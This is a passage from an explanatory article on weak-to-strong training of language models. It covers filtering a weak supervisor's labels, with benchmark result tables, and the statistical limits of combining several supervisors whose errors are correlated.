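| Competition mathematics | Qwen3 1.7B, 4.3% | 18.9% (Qwen3 8B) | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
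| MATH benchmark | Gemma 3 1B, 43.5% | 45.8% (Llama 3.1 8B) | 43.0% | 51.1% | 51.7% |
| Chess puzzles | OLMo2 1B, 28.5% | 0% (OLMo2 13B) | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3 0.6B, 6.9% | 0% (Qwen3 14B) | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |

In each row, the results in the last three columns come from training on the same number of examples. The filter helped in every row, but by very different amounts. In competition mathematics, the Qwen student improved almost as much with unfiltered labels as with filtered ones. The Llama student got worse with unfiltered labels and improved by more than 5 points with filtered ones. In chess, the OLMo2 student trained on filtered labels still scored 13 points below the one trained on correct labels.

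The PGR would be misleading here. In the first row, the student was already so much better than its supervisor that its PGR would be 0.81 before any training. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead divide the student's improvement from training on weak labels by its improvement from training on correct labels. In the first row, this share was 12% for random weak labels and 96% for filtered ones.

In the last row, the student did better with filtered labels than with correct ones. This is partly because some of the supervisor's "wrong" moves were good. Uzunoğlu and colleagues checked the moves that passed the filter but were marked wrong in the puzzle collection, and a chess engine often rated them higher than the official answers. But most of the benefit came from which puzzles the filter selected, since the student still scored 43.6% when the researchers kept the same puzzles and replaced the supervisor's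 moves with the official answers.

The filter tends to select easier inputs, and it can only delete labels. Suppose it works perfectly on the supervisor who uses the threshold 71, and removes every label for inputs from 51 to 70. The remaining labels fit any threshold from 51 to 71 equally well, so they give the student no evidence for the correct threshold over the supervisor's. If the student picks the middle, 61, it is 90% accurate, compared with the supervisor's 80%. To do better, it needs information about the correct labels for the inputs from 51 to 70.

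How well the filter transfers depends on the format of the task. A filter trained on MMLU and applied to the other multiple-choice benchmarks had an average AUC of 0.92 for ranking correct labels above wrong ones. A filter trained on chess and applied to multiple-choice questions had an AUC of 0.556, hardly better than guessing. Even among the multiple-choice benchmarks, the AUC with the Qwen supervisor ranged from 0.76 on questions about social situations to 1.00 on one set of science questions. A score of 1.00 is surprising when the supervisor is right only about half the time overall, and an independent replication would be useful.

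The experiments also needed some information about the target task. For general knowledge and mathematics, Uzunoğlu and colleagues decided how many labels to keep by counting how many of the supervisor's answers were correct. As a more realistic alternative, they suggest checking a small sample of the target labels to find a score above which the error rate is probably below a chosen limit, then keeping only the labels above that score. In one test with a limit of 10%, this kept 16% of the labels. The method adds a safety margin to the observed error rate. At 95% confidence, the margin exceeds 10 points when fewer than 150 of the checked labels pass the filter, so smaller samples can't meet the 10% limit even if they contain no errors.

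This remedy uses data from one task and assumes that the signs of a correct answer are the same on another. As with the test that uses random flips, this assumption is most doubtful when people can check the first task but not the second. The filter also uses the supervisor's internal activity, so in its current form it doesn't work for human supervisors.

### Adding supervisors with different errors

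Supervisors with different systematic errors can correct one another. Suppose three supervisors label the hundred numbers, and each always mislabels the same ones. One uses the threshold 71, one uses the threshold 31, and one is wrong on multiples of 5, so each is 80% accurate. The majority label is wrong only where at least two of them err, which is at 35, 40, 45, 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70, so it is 92% accurate. A student limited to thresholds and trained on these majority labels chooses 50 and is 99% accurate.

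These errors aren't random, but they mostly fall on different numbers. If the second supervisor also uses the threshold 71, the first two outvote the third on every number from 51 to 70. The majority labels then follow the threshold 71 exactly, and the student is 80% accurate. Adding more supervisors who share the error only makes the majority larger.

For supervisors who estimate a quantity, there is a simple formula. If m supervisors have errors that average zero, with the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ between each pair, the variance of their average is

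$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right).$$

If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and ten supervisors reduce the variance to a tenth of σ². With ρ = 0.5, ten supervisors reduce it only to 0.55σ², about as much as 1.8 independent ones would, and adding more never brings it below 0.5σ². If all the supervisors overestimate by 3 on average, adding more supervisors does not reduce that error.

We can't tell which case we're in from the supervisors' agreement, just as we couldn't use the model of rater severity to detect a bias that every rater shared. Li and Cai prove that disagreements reveal only how the supervisors' errors differ. In the second trio above, the two supervisors who use the threshold 71 agree on every number, so a method that judges reliability by agreement would rate them as the most reliable. Such methods usually assume that the supervisors' errors are independent given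 the correct answer.

A suitable independence assumption can supply much of the missing information. Li and Cai show that if there are at least three supervisors, and each one's errors are uncorrelated with what the student learns from the others, the unlabelled data determine everything needed to choose the best mixture except one number. A few clean labels can estimate that number, and the accuracy of the estimate doesn't depend on how many supervisors there are. However, this condition is different from the supervisors' errors being uncorrelated with one another, and it can't be verified from unlabelled data.

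There are reasons to doubt that language models err independently, since many learn from similar text. Li and Cai cite two papers on the problem, one by Goel and colleagues (2025), who argue that similarity between models undermines AI oversight, and one by Kohli (2026), who makes the same case about panels of AI judges. The trust-function experiments by Uzunoğlu and colleagues contain a more indirect test. They trained some students only on labels about which two weak supervisors agreed:

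| General-knowledge student | Random weak labels | Labels two supervisors agreed on | Correct labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo2 7B | 69.3% | 70.9% | 73.8% |
| OLMo2 13B | 74.7% | 76.7% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.5% | 77.2% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 83.8% | 82.9% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 86.0% | 85.1% | 87.0% |

Selecting the labels on which both supervisors agreed helped the OLMo2 students a little but left the larger Qwen students about a point worse off than random selection. If the supervisors had erred independently, we would expect the labels they agreed on to be clearly more accurate. The poor result could come from shared errors, or from the supervisors agreeing mainly on easy questions, from which a strong student learns little. The scores can't separate these explanations because they don't show how often both supervisors were wrong on the same question.

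Directly measuring how correlated supervisors' errors are requires clean labels. If two supervisors are each wrong on 20% of inputs and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on 4%. If a check against clean labels finds that both are wrong on 12%, the correlation between their errors is 0.5. Extra supervisors therefore provide new data, but its value depends on an assumption of independence that only clean labels can test. Those labels also have to come from the kind of input in question, because supervisors who err independently on easy questions may still share a misconception about hard ones.
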